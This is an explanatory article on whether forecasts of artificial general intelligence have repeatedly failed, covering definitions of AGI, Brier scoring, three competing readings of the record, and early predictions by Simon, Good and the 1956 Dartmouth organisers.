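# Have forecasts of artificial general intelligence been repeatedly wrong? The record from 1950 to 2026

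## What an AGI forecast claims and when it counts as wrong

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people at most or all cognitive tasks. A single system could do the work of a bookkeeper, a translator and a physicist. A program that only plays chess is not AGI, however well it plays. Since the 1950s, researchers have predicted dates for AGI's arrival, at first calling it "human-level AI", and people in the field call such a forecast a timeline. Many of the dates have passed, and a common complaint is that AGI is always ten or twenty years away.

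Whether the forecasters were wrong depends on what they claimed. Two people who both predict AGI by 2040 may have different machines in mind. One may mean that AGI will certainly exist by then, while the other means that there is a 50% chance.

### How high the bar stands

"Human-level AI" is the oldest and loosest of the phrases. It doesn't specify which human the machine must match (a typical adult or the best specialist), at which tasks, or whether the machine needs a body. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that collects such forecasts, had to treat several slightly different definitions as one to plot past surveys on a single chart.

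AGI, the newer term, still has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, lists several definitions. OpenAI's charter sets the threshold at "most economically valuable work", which leaves the meaning of "most" open to dispute. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as their standard and give systems a percentage score based on ten cognitive domains, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. A much stricter definition requires a system to equal or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasting websites such as Metaculus, where members of the public post probabilities, need a test that somebody can check. Sarma and colleagues point out that a checkable test is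 narrower than the general idea and so easier to pass, which probably makes the forecast dates on these sites earlier.

Two more terms come from surveys that AI Impacts has run since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines both. High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, exists once machines without human help can do "every task better and more cheaply" than human workers. Full automation of labor exists when, for any occupation, engineers could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents to both questions are told to ignore work that requires being human, such as sitting on a jury, and to think of "feasibility, not adoption". Full automation of labor could therefore exist while every surgeon still had a job, provided that machines could have replaced them all.

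These conditions are strict. "Every task" means that a single exception is enough to rule out HLMI, and a machine that could do anything a person does, but at ten times the wage, would not qualify either. The abbreviation has also had more than one meaning. Müller and Bostrom (2025) asked about HLMI in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey that first appeared in a book in 2016, but according to the RAND report they meant machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is a far lower bar.

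So one person can give several dates without contradicting herself. Many researchers seem to expect that the last few percent of tasks will take as long to automate as all the rest. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when there would be an even chance of AI systems that could automate a given share of the tasks people do for pay. The median answer was 25 years for 90% of tasks and 50 years for 99%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, makes a similar division. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he gives even odds that an agent will be able to handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform by 2028. He expects "full AGI", which would also cover work such as devising new scientific theories, three to six years after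 that.

The use of AI also lags behind its ability. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance by 2034. The post separately gives only a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs within ten years of reaching that point. A reader could fairly cite the post as a forecast of AGI in 2034 or as a reason to doubt that AI will do most office work by 2040. Sarma and colleagues make the same point with two imaginary experts. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both turn out to be right.

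The two AI Impacts milestones are harder to reconcile. Machines that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation, or nearly. Yet respondents put full automation of labor decades after HLMI, at 2098 against 2042 in the newest round, which Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported. In the 2023 round, at least, different respondents answered the two questions, so the gap does not show individuals contradicting themselves. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes it, and they offer some candidates:

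- Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption".
- The question on full automation comes after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that machines would take over late. Thinking through hard cases may push the date back.
- Some respondents may take "occupations" to include physical work and "tasks" to leave it out, or may answer about adoption in spite of the instruction.

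Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treats the two milestones as different framings of one question and merges the answers. This is a judgement call, but he has a practical reason for it. Of the 20 articles he checked that cite the 2023 survey, seven gave a figure for either milestone, and six of those gave only the earlier date, the one for HLMI.

### Flat dates, ranges, even odds and likeliest years

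The simplest claim is a date with no stated uncertainty. "Machines will match people by 1985" is an example, and it failed at the end of 1985. The only possible defence is that the speaker had a lower standard in mind for matching people.

A forecast range may come with or without a probability. "Between 2030 and 2050", with no probability attached, is wrong if AGI comes in 2029 or has not come by 2051. *My AI Opinions* gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and a 75% chance by 2045. That puts only a 50% chance on the years between, so a miss would hardly count against the forecast. Adamczewski recommends attaching probabilities to ranges in surveys too. His summary of the 2023 round, which merges the two milestones, gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

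A 50% date, or median date, is the year by which a forecaster gives AGI an even chance of having arrived. Suppose that it passes and nothing has come. How much does this count against her? Imagine an observer who is torn between two opinions: either her probabilities are sound, or she always names dates that are far too early. If she is sound, the miss had a chance of one half. If she is always too early, it was bound to happen. The observer's odds move from 1:1 to 2:1 against her, and no further. (A missed 90% date would move them to 10:1.)

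Repeated misses are stronger evidence of poor forecasting than a single miss, but only if the forecasts are independent. If a well-calibrated forecaster gave 50% dates for ten unrelated events, all ten dates would pass without the event about once in a thousand times. But ten forecasters who each gave AGI a 50% date before 2000 were forecasting the same event, so they missed together, and their ten misses are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be.

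The 50% date that a survey reports may not be the forecast of anyone who took part. In the AI Impacts surveys, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's pairs, average the curves, and report the year in which the average crosses 50%. The result also depends a good deal on how the question is asked. In 2023, half of the respondents were given probabilities and filled in years, and their answers put HLMI 17 years away. The other half were given years and filled in probabilities, and their answers put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues weighted the two forms equally because they could not tell which was more accurate.

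A forecast may also give the most likely year, which is the peak of the forecaster's probability curve. This year usually comes before the 50% date, because there is a limit to how early AGI can arrive but it could arrive centuries late, and those late possibilities make the 50% date later. According to the website AIGazine, a forecast Legg made in 2009 had its most likely year near 2025 and its expected value (the average of all the years, each weighted by its probability) around 2028. If the peak year holds only 5% of the probability, the forecaster was 95% sure that AGI would *not* arrive that year, so the year passing without AGI is almost no evidence against the forecast. Testing the forecast requires the rest of the curve.

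### Putting a number on a miss

Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst.

Suppose three people forecast whether AGI would exist by a certain year, and it did not. The one who gave it a 10% chance scores 0.1² = 0.01, the one who gave it 50% scores 0.5² = 0.25, and the one who named a date without qualification, which amounts to 100%, scores 1. Had AGI arrived, the scores would have been 0.81, 0.25 and 0. Lower scores are better, so a cautious forecast does well only if AGI does not arrive.

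The square has a purpose. If the true chance of an event is *p* and a forecaster states *q*, her score will on average be

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

She cannot change the last term, and the other is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so she does best by stating what she believes. This is true only on average. Suppose the true chance of AGI by the year in question was 40%. The forecaster who said 50% was much closer than the one who said 10%, but there was a 60% chance that AGI would not arrive and the one who said 10% would get the better score. People who keep such scores therefore average them over many questions.

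A forecast that gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date gets a Brier score of 0.25 at that date whether or not AGI has arrived. The score can distinguish good forecasts from bad ones only at dates for which the forecaster gave a different probability. The 2023 survey, for instance, also gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, and that part of the forecast can be scored first.

A forecast that AGI will arrive by a certain date can't be scored until that date. A forecaster who moves her date before then has changed her mind, but her original forecast hasn't yet been shown to be wrong. Sarma and colleagues conclude that nobody yet has a track record on AGI itself, and they warn that skill at short, well-specified questions may not carry over. Forecasts of nearer milestones can partly substitute for that record. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters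 Update Their AI Timelines*, asked how long a software task, measured in hours of expert work, AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster (a person with a documented record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) answered 3.5. Those answers can be checked within months.

Scoring also requires agreement about whether AGI has arrived. Old forecasts are easy to score, since nobody maintains that AGI existed in 1985. Recent ones may be harder, because 22.3% of the 103 researchers in a Cybernews poll, which Playtech reported in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, think that AGI already exists. Some forecasts are also conditional. The HLMI respondents assumed that no war or other disaster would stop research, so their forecasts would no longer apply if one stopped it for a decade.

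### Who was forecasting

The record falls into three periods, divided by the mid-1970s, when funding for AI and confidence in it first fell sharply, and 2020, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-3. Counts of predictions can be misleading. The database that AI Impacts had built by 2015 held 1,300 public predictions, but 888 came from one informal online poll, and only 65 were made outside any survey.

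| Period | Who was forecasting | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1973 | Mostly the founders of the field, each speaking for himself | Early programs that played board games and proved theorems; the growth of computers |
| 1974–2019 | Individual researchers and futurists; later also surveys of researchers | Computing power compared with estimates of what the brain does; personal judgement |
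| 2020–2026 | Thousands of researchers in surveys, forecasting websites, modelling teams, heads of AI companies | What language models can do; trends in computing power, investment and the length of tasks that AI completes |

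## Three views of what the record shows

People who know the history of AGI forecasts disagree about what it shows. Some conclude that a forecast of AGI within ten or twenty years deserves little belief, because so many like it have failed. Others reply that few experts ever made such forecasts, and that forecasters now have measurements that nobody had in 1965. A third group thinks that nobody can date AGI at all, which would make a confident "not for fifty years" as unreliable as a confident "by 2030". Most of these writers never laid out their case as a list of premises, and several would accept parts of a rival case.

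### The record counts against short forecasts

The sceptical case has four premises:

1. In each period of fast progress, researchers took success at some narrow task for the first step towards general intelligence.
2. Each time, the hard part turned out to lie elsewhere, mostly in things that people do without effort.
3. Researchers still do not know how to give machines those abilities, and the latest successes are again successes at particular tasks.
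4. People who forecast AGI gain money and attention when others believe them, and lose little when they are wrong.

If all of this is true, a new forecast that AGI will arrive within a decade or two probably repeats the earlier mistake, and the forecaster's expertise does little to prevent that.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, described the history as a cycle in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). An apparent breakthrough leads researchers to promise rapid progress, governments and companies fund the work, progress stalls, and the money and jobs disappear. She identified two full cycles, which ended in the 1970s and the late 1980s, and thought the pattern was likely to continue with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. In the 1980s, progress stalled on expert systems, programs that applied rules written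 down by human specialists, because they failed when a situation did not fit the rules. The specialists had relied on common sense without noticing it, so they had never written it down.

The first-step fallacy is the mistake of treating a narrow success as a first step towards AGI. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research since his 1965 report, adopted it. According to Dreyfus, people who commit the fallacy assume that a single path leads from the earliest programs to general intelligence, so they count every improvement, however small, as progress along it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell found people using "first step" or similar words about the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson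 and the language model GPT-3.

Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes a *Fortune* article that was already warning of the first-step fallacy in 1982. The article gave the "combinatorial explosion" as one reason the second step so often failed. When a program solves a problem by searching through possibilities, the number it must check multiplies with each step it looks ahead. With 30 options at each step, looking three steps ahead means checking 27,000 sequences, and looking six ahead means checking 729 million. A method that worked well on a toy problem could therefore be hopeless on a real one.

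Mitchell argues that experts keep making this mistake mainly because people misjudge which tasks are difficult. Chess and algebra feel hard to us, while recognising a face or walking down a crowded street feels easy. For machines the reverse has often been true, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He explained that evolution had about a billion years to work on perception and movement, whereas deliberate reasoning is a thin, recent addition. People who see a machine beat a chess grandmaster therefore assume it is most of the way to human intelligence, when it may have done only the easier part.

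Brooks (2017), a roboticist who used to run a large computer science laboratory at MIT, adds that people judge machines as they judge one another. If a stranger tells you that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, you can assume she knows what shape a Frisbee is and whether a three-month-old baby could play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the same caption but could not answer questions about either. Brooks says that people who infer such knowledge from the caption are confusing performance with competence.

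The words researchers choose make the confusion worse. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized colleagues for naming a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell makes the same complaint about AI tests. After machines beat people on tests with "reading comprehension" or "language understanding" in their names, sometimes by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions, headlines announced that computers read better than people.

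The premise about incentives has support from inside the field. Patrick Winston, an AI researcher, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was scarce he and his colleagues had slipped into "ever-increasing exaggeration". The careers organisation 80,000 Hours says in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that optimists are more likely to become leaders of today's AI companies, and that these leaders want to promote their work and raise money. On the premise that forecasters lose little by being wrong, Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, report a common explanation of why forecasters might favour dates 15 to 25 years away. Such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but too distant to prove her wrong during her current career.

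But a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that a particular date is wrong, or by how much. 80,000 Hours also points out that company leaders know most about the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, even if they were too optimistic.

Some of the sceptics' evidence is now out of date. Current chatbots easily answer Brooks's questions about Frisbees. He also wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into her first programming class, but 80,000 Hours judges that AI could write simple Python code by 2024 at the latest. Mitchell's remaining obstacle is common sense, but she observes that the term has come to cover whatever current systems lack. Under that definition, AI systems would lack common sense however much they improved.

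The first-step fallacy also has a limit as an objection, because an improvement that need not be progress towards AGI may still be progress. The monkey in the tree was no nearer to the moon, but someone who saw a rocket reach orbit in 1957 and expected a moon landing would have been right. In a forum discussion of *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected on these grounds to Mitchell's use of GPT-3 as an example. He agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited training data and tasks with little, but thought it misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence.

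Two of the sceptics have published their own predictions. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, the psychologist Gary Marcus predicts that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and scores 16 of his own 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. However, someone who predicted every year that AGI would not arrive the next year would be wrong at most once. Brooks published dated predictions running to 2050 on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them (Brooks, 2024, *Predictions Scorecard, 2024 January 01*). He did so until he retired the tables in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026). By then few dates were still coming due, and he says many technologies had developed in ways nobody had expected.

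### Past failures say little about present forecasts

People who trust today's forecasts more than the old ones think that this history lumps together very different things. No single writer gives the whole of their case, but it has four parts:

1. **Few experts forecast AGI soon, and they did so mainly in one period.** Muehlhauser read histories of the field and traced many published predictions to their original sources. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people exaggerate even some of the best-known predictions from those years. He also sorted a collection of 65 individual forecasts by who had made them. Only five came from the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 came from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from people who answered one interviewer's questions in 2011 and 2012.
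2. **The field learned from its failure.** By the mid-1970s, according to Muehlhauser, most researchers had begun to see how hard the problem was, and few still discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about selling expert systems for narrow jobs. Researchers themselves introduced the phrase "AI winter", at a 1984 panel where senior scientists warned their colleagues against promising too much.
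3. **Today's forecasters can extrapolate from measurements.** They have records of the computing power that goes into each model, of how performance improves as that power grows, and of the length of the tasks that AI systems complete. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, whose predictions from the 1960s people quote most often, had nothing comparable.
4. **Recent errors have often run the other way.** In 2022, AI researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey expected that AI would be unable to write simple Python code until about 2027. A year later they said 2025, and 80,000 Hours thinks that AI may already have met the condition by then.

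On this view, the failed forecasts of the 1960s came from a small group of founders who were guessing at the start of a new science, so they give little reason to doubt a forecaster who uses different methods sixty years later.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, is one such forecaster. Its reasoning starts from the length of tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Length here means how long the task takes a human professional. According to Sarma and colleagues, it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If that trend continues, agents would be able to do week-long tasks by the late 2020s, or by early 2027 if a recent acceleration lasts. They could then do much of AI research, which would speed up further improvements. 80,000 Hours reports that a forecast for the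 project put the chance of "superhuman coders" arriving in 2027 at roughly 25%.

Some earlier forecasters did have a trend to work from, so the claim that they had none is too strong. Muehlhauser's sources contained only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated the growth of computing power to when it would match an estimate of the brain's. That growth was one of the steadiest trends in the history of technology. But the dates also depended on a guess that this much computing power would be enough for human-level AI.

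METR's measure comes closer to measuring general intelligence, because it tracks what systems can do and not just how large they are. But forecasts based on it still rely on a similar guess, that an AI able to finish long software tasks is close to one that can do everything else. Sarma and colleagues, who think well of trend extrapolation, say it is unclear how such measures relate to general intelligence. Developers may also train their systems to do well on a well-known test, so that scores rise faster than ability. And forecasters can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau by extrapolating a trend.

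Brooks gives a good example of a trend that stopped. The memory of a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have brought it to about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, when the best iPod on sale had 128. Customers had stopped wanting more once the device could hold all their music. Brooks also doubted that AI progress was exponential. He saw the success of deep learning as an isolated event, thirty years in the making, and thought no law determined when the next one would come. Later research counts against him to some extent. Sarma and colleagues describe a regular relation between computing power and model performance that has held through several tenfold increases in computing power.

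They also see a difference in spending. Cyc, which they call the most ambitious single AI project of the 1980s boom, received about $500 million over a decade, while Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend more than $300 billion in 2025 alone. Companies investing that much have a lot to lose if they are wrong. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because it sets one project against the spending of four of the world's largest companies. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the whole AI industry had reached billions of dollars by 1988. Sarma and colleagues add that the biggest spenders often make the boldest forecasts, so their spending isn't independent evidence for those forecasts. A firm may also spend simply because it fears that a competitor will reach AGI first.

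Mitchell and Muehlhauser disagree about the 1980s. Mitchell includes the decade in the series of disappointments and notes that the United States government's Strategic Computing Initiative paid for work towards general AI. Muehlhauser found the evidence mixed but thought the excitement was mainly about narrow products. Both may be right, since a government can fund ambitious research without anyone predicting a date for AGI. The 1980s count as a second case of enthusiasm for AI exceeding results, but they are hardly evidence that experts keep giving dates for AGI that turn out to be wrong.

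Muehlhauser admits a weakness in his evidence that few experts made such forecasts. Most early publications in the field don't mention the speed of progress, and researchers with doubts may have had less reason to write about them than optimists had to write about their hopes. But some of the researchers who wrote nothing on the subject could also have been optimists. In the only early survey he found, from 1972, 27% of 67 computer scientists expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, which is a minority but a much larger group than a few famous founders.

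### Nobody can date AGI well, early or late

The third case concerns the task of forecasting AGI more than the people who attempt it:

1. Experts judge well at tasks that repeat, that soon show them their errors and that they can break into parts. They judge badly at tasks without these features.
2. Putting a date on AGI lacks nearly all of them.
3. AGI may require new ideas, and nobody can say when a new idea will come.
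4. When experts disagree about the date, outsiders have no reliable way to tell who is right.

It follows that any date for AGI, near or distant, should come with a very wide margin of error.

Armstrong and Sotala took the first premise from research on experts in many fields. The psychologist James Shanteau had drawn up a list of the features that go with good and bad judgement, given here in plainer words:

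| Experts tend to judge well when | Experts tend to judge badly when |
|---|---|
| they find out whether they were right | they do not find out |
| the task repeats | the task is unique |
| they can break the problem into parts | they cannot break it into parts |
| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
| tools that help with the decision are common | such tools are rare |
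| the problem is fairly predictable | the problem is less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| what they are judging stays the same | what they are judging changes |
| they agree on what they are looking at | they disagree on what they are looking at |
| they are judging things | they are judging behaviour |

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and she makes hundreds of such forecasts a year. If it rains on only half of her 70% days, she can see this and adjust her forecasts. An AGI forecaster makes a few predictions in a lifetime, all about the same event, and may retire before learning whether any was right. Armstrong and Sotala found only one feature clearly in the AGI forecaster's favour, that people expect and forgive errors in such forecasts. They weren't sure that every item on the list applied,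 since it is hard to say, for instance, whether a forecast about AGI concerns a thing or its behaviour.

According to *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), the main lesson of this research is that the quality of an expert's judgement depends mostly on the task. A brilliant researcher should therefore do little better than anyone else at predicting when AGI will arrive. The forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala had collected fitted this, since experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts and gaps of fifty years between predicted dates were common.

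#### Steady work and insight

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish achievements that need only "grind", meaning hard work and money, from those that need insight. People predict steady work fairly well. Video games come out later than their makers promise, but seldom absurdly late, although making them takes a good deal of creativity. Insight is different. Mathematicians rarely say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859, because the proof may depend on an idea that nobody has had. With AGI the position could be worse still. The Riemann hypothesis at least has an exact statement, whereas nobody knows which ideas AGI would need, if it needs any. (If several different ideas would each be enough, the wait becomes somewhat easier to predict, but that would need showing too.)

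Many forecasters assume that steady work will be enough to produce AGI. They estimate the computing power of the brain and predict AGI for the year when computers will match it. Armstrong and Sotala argue that forecasters must first show that no new ideas are necessary, and that they often skip this step. They do not object to the calculation itself. They consider one of the few convincing arguments of this kind to be the one for whole brain emulation, the proposal to scan a human brain in detail and run a copy of it on a computer.

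The 2014 paper adds that the distinction is a matter of degree, and the present dispute is about that degree. Sarma and colleagues think this is probably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. Some researchers expect that more computing power and data, with modest improvements in design, will turn today's kind of system into AGI. Others, such as the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, think that today's language models lack something basic that researchers still have to invent, such as an internal model of how the world works. If LeCun is right, a steady trend in what language models can do is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, because it doesn't measure how close researchers are to inventing the missing part.

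#### Choosing between experts, and errors in both directions

Listening to the best experts may not solve the problem for outsiders. Armstrong and colleagues examined two early cases. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched AI as a field, were as well qualified as anyone alive and had divided their task sensibly into parts, but their expectations proved badly wrong. Dreyfus was a philosopher with no background in AI, yet many of his criticisms proved right. These are only two cases, and Armstrong and colleagues chose famous ones, but the difficulty persists. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, who work in the same organisation and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

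Most of the famous failed forecasts gave dates that were too early. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that experts also err in the other direction. He cited Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and then flew with him in 1903. Yudkowsky concluded that AGI may look distant to most researchers until shortly before it arrives, and that no event will make everyone agree that it is near. An anecdote like this shows that such errors happen, but not how often.

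Recent AGI forecasts have been unstable enough to support his point. In 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus put AGI about 50 years away, around 2070. By February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, the median was 2033. New evidence may have justified the entire change, but it would still have been unwise in 2020 to plan around 2070, and it may be unwise now to plan around 2033.

Sarma and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that surveys, forecasting websites and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They describe these methods as independent, but the forecasters were all watching the same language models improve, and many read one another's work.

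#### How much uncertainty leaves open

People who agree that nobody knows the date can still give very different probabilities to AGI in the next twenty years. Muehlhauser quotes a 1977 remark by John McCarthy, one of the organisers at Dartmouth, that human-level AI would take "five to 500 years". A listener who accepted this range could have put the chance of human-level AI by 1997 at about 3% or about 30%. She would get 3% if she treated every year in the range as equally likely, because the years from 5 to 20 make up 15 of the 495. She would get 30% if she treated every doubling of the wait as equally likely, so that 5 to 10 years had the same chance as 10 to 20 or 100 to 200. There are about 6.6 doublings between 5 and 500, and two of them fall in the first 20 years.

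People who distrust all AGI forecasts can still disagree about what to do. 80,000 Hours concludes that expert opinion neither shows that AGI will arrive soon nor rules it out, and takes this as a reason for concern. If 30% of experts said that your plane was going to explode and 70% said that it was safe, you would not treat their disagreement as a reason to board.

The case against predicting a date for AGI is also weaker for some forecasts than for others. Shanteau's list describes conditions that a forecaster can partly change. She can divide the problem into parts, publish predictions about the next year or two and learn from the results, or build a simple model and use it to calculate the date. Armstrong and colleagues think the best forecasts probably come from such models. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project who extrapolates task lengths and checks the result every few months follows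 much of their advice. She still has to judge what length of task would amount to AGI, and she has no way to check that judgment.

### Where the three views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions.

1. **Did experts really make such forecasts?** Mitchell's history is much stronger if leading researchers repeatedly gave near dates for human-level AI. It is weaker if a few people did so in the 1960s and later writers kept quoting them. The original texts matter here, because some famous predictions look different in context.
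2. **Does the predicted distance stay the same?** If forecasters in every decade put AGI about twenty years away, their dates probably reflect a habit and say nothing about how close it is. If the distance has been shrinking as the systems improve, the dates may be tracking something real.
3. **Have today's forecasters shown any skill?** So far only forecasts of nearer milestones can answer this. According to 80,000 Hours, company leaders have been too optimistic and AI researchers too pessimistic, while a group of superforecasters made predictions in 2022 about the growth of computing power that have already failed.
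4. **How far should past failure lower the probability today?** People could agree on the other three answers and still differ on this one, because it depends on what they count. The record might contain one failed boom, two failed booms or dozens of failed forecasts, and someone who counts dozens will end up with a much lower probability than someone who counts one.

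## What researchers predicted from 1950 to 1973

Most of the failed forecasts of human-level AI that people still quote date from between 1957 and 1970. A handful of researchers made them, and later writers have often repeated the striking sentence without the paragraph around it. Some of these statements were real forecasts of human-level AI, and they failed. Others had no date or concerned something narrower, and a journalist may have invented one of them. (Alan Turing's prediction of 1950, also much quoted, was about how well computers would do in a conversation test by 2000, so it was a forecast of a single milestone.)

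### The Dartmouth proposal

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a workshop at Dartmouth College the following summer. Their proposal introduced the term "artificial intelligence". They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They set no date for this, but they thought ten carefully chosen scientists could make "a significant advance" in one summer on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves.

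The four men did not create intelligent computers in one summer, as Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of American donors, remarks, but they had never promised to. Armstrong and colleagues sort predictions about AI into four types: dates, scenarios, plans, and general claims about the problem. The proposal fits best among the plans, since in it the men told a funder what would follow if he paid for the work. According to Muehlhauser, McCarthy said at a conference in 2006 that the workshop had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

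The histories that Muehlhauser read suggest two reasons for the founders' optimism. Many of them believed that the same few principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, so that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human thought. They also expected to learn how people think within a matter of years. If both beliefs had been true, human-level AI might well have followed quickly.

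### Simon's "visible future" and "any work that a man can do"

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI researcher, made two of the most quoted predictions. He gave the first in a 1957 speech that he wrote with his colleague Allen Newell. Simon said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reproduces the passage.

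Simon did not say how long "a visible future" was. The speech also contained several ten-year predictions, including one about chess, and Conversable Economist reads the whole lecture as looking about ten years ahead. Muehlhauser finds it unclear what Simon meant, but thinks Simon sounded hopeful about highly general AI within a few decades. Simon also described the range of problems that machines would handle without saying how well they would solve them. The remark shows that he was very optimistic, but it has no deadline that could have passed.

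The second prediction does have a deadline. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Writers often date this sentence to 1965, the year of Simon's book *The shape of automation for men and management*. That date would move the deadline from 1980 to 1985. *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001*, an annotated reading list, treats the book as another version of his *The New Science of Management Decision* and dates the work to the early 1960s.

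The sentence comes from a passage about which jobs people would still hold in twenty years. Simon's answer relied on comparative advantage, the economic principle that work should go to whoever is relatively best at it. If a machine keeps accounts a hundred times as fast as a person but repairs roofs only twice as fast, then as long as machines are scarce, a firm gets the most done by giving them the accounts and having people repair the roofs. Simon expected people to keep jobs in rough physical surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, along with some face-to-face services and "some kinds of nonprogrammed problem solving".

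Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon was forecasting human-level AI. The principle of comparative advantage alone doesn't support that doubt, because people would keep a comparative advantage in something even if machines were better at everything. Simon's list of jobs supports it better. Nonprogrammed problems are problems nobody has a set procedure for, and a machine relatively weak at them would be weak in an important part of general intelligence.

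His other writing also suggests that he did not expect human-level machines to become widespread. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Simon (1966) called automation a "bogeyman" that distracted people from real problems. He assumed that the average person would have $14,000 a year to spend in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006. That doubling requires growth of about 3.5% a year, which is healthy but ordinary. Someone who thought that machines would soon replace any worker cheaply would probably have expected much faster growth.

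Whether Simon forecast human-level AI therefore depends on the definition. He did not predict HLMI, since he never said that machines would do every task more cheaply than people. But he did say without qualification that they would be *capable* of any human work by 1980, which was wrong. Simon also made an economic forecast in a 1960 paper, which described how people and computers would share a company's work in 1985. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Langlois (2002) thought that its predictions held up "remarkably well", perhaps unlike Simon's better-known ones about AI research.

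### Good's four dates

The British mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good gave more dates than anyone else in the period and explained them more fully. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958, he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½. That gives a range of about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1988.

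Good set a high bar for "really useful", because he thought an artificial brain would be of little use until it was almost able to design a better one. Once it could do that, he expected an "explosion" to follow and people to hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines.

The guess was also conditional, which makes it much weaker than it looks. It applied only if somebody built such a brain within 100 years, which Good considered "odds on", or more likely than not. Suppose "odds on" meant 60%, and he left a one-in-six chance that the brain, if built, would come after the end of his range. His overall probability of an artificial brain by 1988 would then have been 0.6 × 5/6, or 50%. He gave neither figure, but on any similar reading the miss counts only mildly against him.

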